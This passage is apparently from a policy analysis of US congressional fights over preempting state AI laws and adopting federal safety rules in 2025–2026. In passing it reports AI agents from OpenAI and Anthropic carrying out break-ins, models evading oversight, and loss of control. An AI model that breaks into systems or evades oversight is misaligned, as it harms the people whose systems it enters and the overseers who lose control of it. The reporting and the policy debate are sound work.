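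Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, came closest to discussing loss of control. He said developers did not fully understand their own systems, and he mentioned a widely held view that AI could reach a point, such as when it can improve itself, after which its progress would be very hard to stop. "We only get one shot," he said. He wanted the government to pay for more research on safety and alignment because companies lacked the incentive to do enough. He also saw merit in the reporting and transparency rules of SB 53, which was then awaiting Governor Newsom's signature. But Kiley spent his five minutes on a statement and asked the witnesses no questions. The next member to speak, Deborah Ross of North Carolina, turned to copyright and children.

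The framing also affected the Democrats. Lieu asked Richards how a developer could comply if one state required tests in 27 areas and another required them in 35. Richards said this would be "very challenging" and that he would welcome a reasonable federal law, a concession useful to Issa. A hearing on whether developers should have to test their models at all might have produced different concessions, perhaps from Frazier, who called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill on AI development and liked its disclosures and whistleblower protections.

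A chair's control has limits, however. Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that a broad ban could also eliminate lawsuits under the common law, the rules judges have developed through past cases. He and Jamie Raskin named several parents in the room whose children had died or been harmed after using chatbots. Eric Swalwell of California spent most of his time on the suspension of Jimmy Kimmel's show.

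Raskin asked whether Congress had ever blocked state laws while offering nothing in their place, and Richards could not think of a case. The 1998 law that barred new state taxes on internet access, which Thierer had praised earlier in the hearing, is at least a partial example. It was narrower than the moratorium, though, because it covered one kind of tax rather than a whole technology.

By the end, the two sides were closer than the title had suggested. Zoe Lofgren reminded the subcommittee that she had criticized Scott Wiener's SB 1047, but she called preempting state laws with nothing ready to replace them "problematic". Issa said he completely agreed that Congress needed to act and that preemption without a solution "would not be well received".

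### The defense bill and Trump's order

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense authorization, and Trump publicly endorsed a single federal standard. Senator Ed Markey responded on November 20 with a letter to his Democratic colleagues. He asked them to commit to opposing the whole defense bill and accused technology companies of trying to "sneak" the provision into it (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

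The provision had less chance of passing in the defense bill than it had in the budget bill. Republicans needed some Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end debate in the Senate, and several Republicans still objected. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up in early December, and Congress passed the bill without the provision.

Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025, could not cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do, so it used indirect methods:

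- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and those states could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission would look for ways to override state rules with existing federal powers.
- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempted state rules.

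The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false answers. This is the censorship argument applied to a state law. Colorado's law covers biased decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, and has little to do with AI catastrophe.

The order also shows that the White House had learned from Blackburn's revolt. It directed the advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, but this exception covered only the draft law, not the lawsuits. Skeptics had now lost twice in Congress and obtained part of what they wanted from the president, through an order that the next president could revoke.

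### The House draft of June 2026

The next major attempt at preemption included safety rules. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states would be unable to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but could still regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

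In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to cover models a company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

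Much of the draft came from California's SB 53, which uses the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophe. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. Less than a year after Issa's hearing, a Republican had proposed applying the central ideas of a California safety law nationwide. The skeptics kept preemption, but it was shorter and narrower than the ten-year ban.

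Safety groups disagreed about the draft's contents but all opposed preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum standards states had set into a national maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position.

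Carson's complaint has force because a maximum is risky when the technology changes quickly. A state could not respond to a new danger in model development until the three years ended or Congress acted, and Congress had taken more than three years to produce even this draft. Obernolte's best answer is that companies train one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for everyone. Later House bills that set a federal minimum and keep stronger state laws avoid Carson's objection, but they give companies less of the uniformity they want from federal rules.

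Party leaders did not back the draft. Lieu shared Trahan's sense of urgency but told the Miami Herald that "in Congress, you have to build a consensus". He helps lead a commission of House Democrats that was writing its own plan, which he promised to give Hakeem Jeffries by the end of the year. Scalise preferred to wait for legislation from Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee. He supported preemption, according to ArcaMax, but did not say how long it should last.

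Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act also went to Guthrie's committee. House leaders control the floor schedule, and they held no votes on that summer's AI bills. This is only weak evidence of the skeptics' influence, because mild bills on present harms were also waiting for votes.

### The safety caucus

On November 19, 2026, 26 House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by George Whitesides (D-CA), Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) and Don Beyer (D-VA). *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the founders cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Whitesides named catastrophic misuse and loss of control among the dangers, both of which the 2024 task force had largely passed over.

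The caucus plans to propose and endorse bills and to arrange briefings from developers, outside experts and officials after serious incidents. Whitesides said most other House groups either educated members or worked within one party. But as a voluntary association, a caucus cannot issue subpoenas, hold markups or send a bill to the floor.

Seven of the caucus's members are Republicans. Wheatley finds that number surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation, but it is a small share of the more than 200 Republicans in the House. Joining does not commit a member to any particular bill, and even Cruz could accept the caucus's promise of "targeted solutions" that protect American leadership. The seven may matter most as possible votes for a compromise, since they have publicly told their constituents that the danger deserves attention.

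### Who takes over in January 2027

When Democrats take control, their ranking members are in line for the chairs: Cantwell at Senate Commerce, Raskin at House Judiciary, Lofgren at House Science, and Frank Pallone at House Energy and Commerce. The party still has to confirm them, but it usually promotes its ranking members.

The change will not simply replace skeptics with believers. Cantwell wants binding standards and outside audits for the most advanced models, but Lofgren was a leading critic of SB 1047. Lofgren has since supported writing the government's AI testing center into law, so she may favor tests while resisting penalties for failing them. Hawley, who fears AI, will lose the subcommittee he used for his hearing on rogue agents, because Republicans will lose their chairs whatever their views on AI.

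Some Democrats want a new committee as well. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona cited the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger when he asked John Thune and Chuck Schumer for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the new Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted a panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter published after the election, John Hickenlooper said such a committee could "complement" the existing ones and keep constant attention on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office 2026). House Democrats had begun preparing for a select committee with subpoena power even before they won (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

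A select committee would have time for AI that Commerce and Judiciary lack, and it could subpoena internal records that OpenAI and Anthropic can now choose not to share. However, many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. The chamber would have to grant that power, which would probably take some away from chairs who have waited years for their positions. Lofgren suggested in 2025 that the House revive its AI task force inside her own Science Committee, where it would not take power from her committee.

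Congress could also create a joint committee. Most joint committees only study and advise, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, set up in 1946, could write legislation and dominated nuclear policy for three decades. It also became known for promoting the industry it oversaw, which should worry anyone who shares Cruz's concern about regulatory capture.

### What skeptics can still block

Republicans will have few ways to stop a bill in the House. Their power will be in the Senate, where Democrats will need four more votes to end debate on most bills. Hawley and Todd Young have both sponsored bills on AI testing, but two more Republicans would have to join them, and all four would have to accept the same text. A resolution to create a Senate select committee could face the same obstacle.

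Cruz could again offer dozens of amendments in committee and object to requests for unanimous consent, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Even if Trump signed a safety law, his appointees would carry it out, and under Cantwell's framework the standards would come from NIST, which is part of his Commerce Department.

These powers give skeptics something to trade. Most of them want national rules that override state AI laws, and they have failed to get them without offering safety rules in return. Democrats want safety rules but can't pass them alone. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* reports that Lieu was already asking the White House and the industry whether they would rather have AI regulation from 17 states or from Congress. The Obernolte-Trahan draft is one such bargain, and the Senate talks among Cruz, Thune and Amy Klobuchar were heading toward another. In both, the hard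 questions were how much state law to override and how much federal protection to require in exchange.
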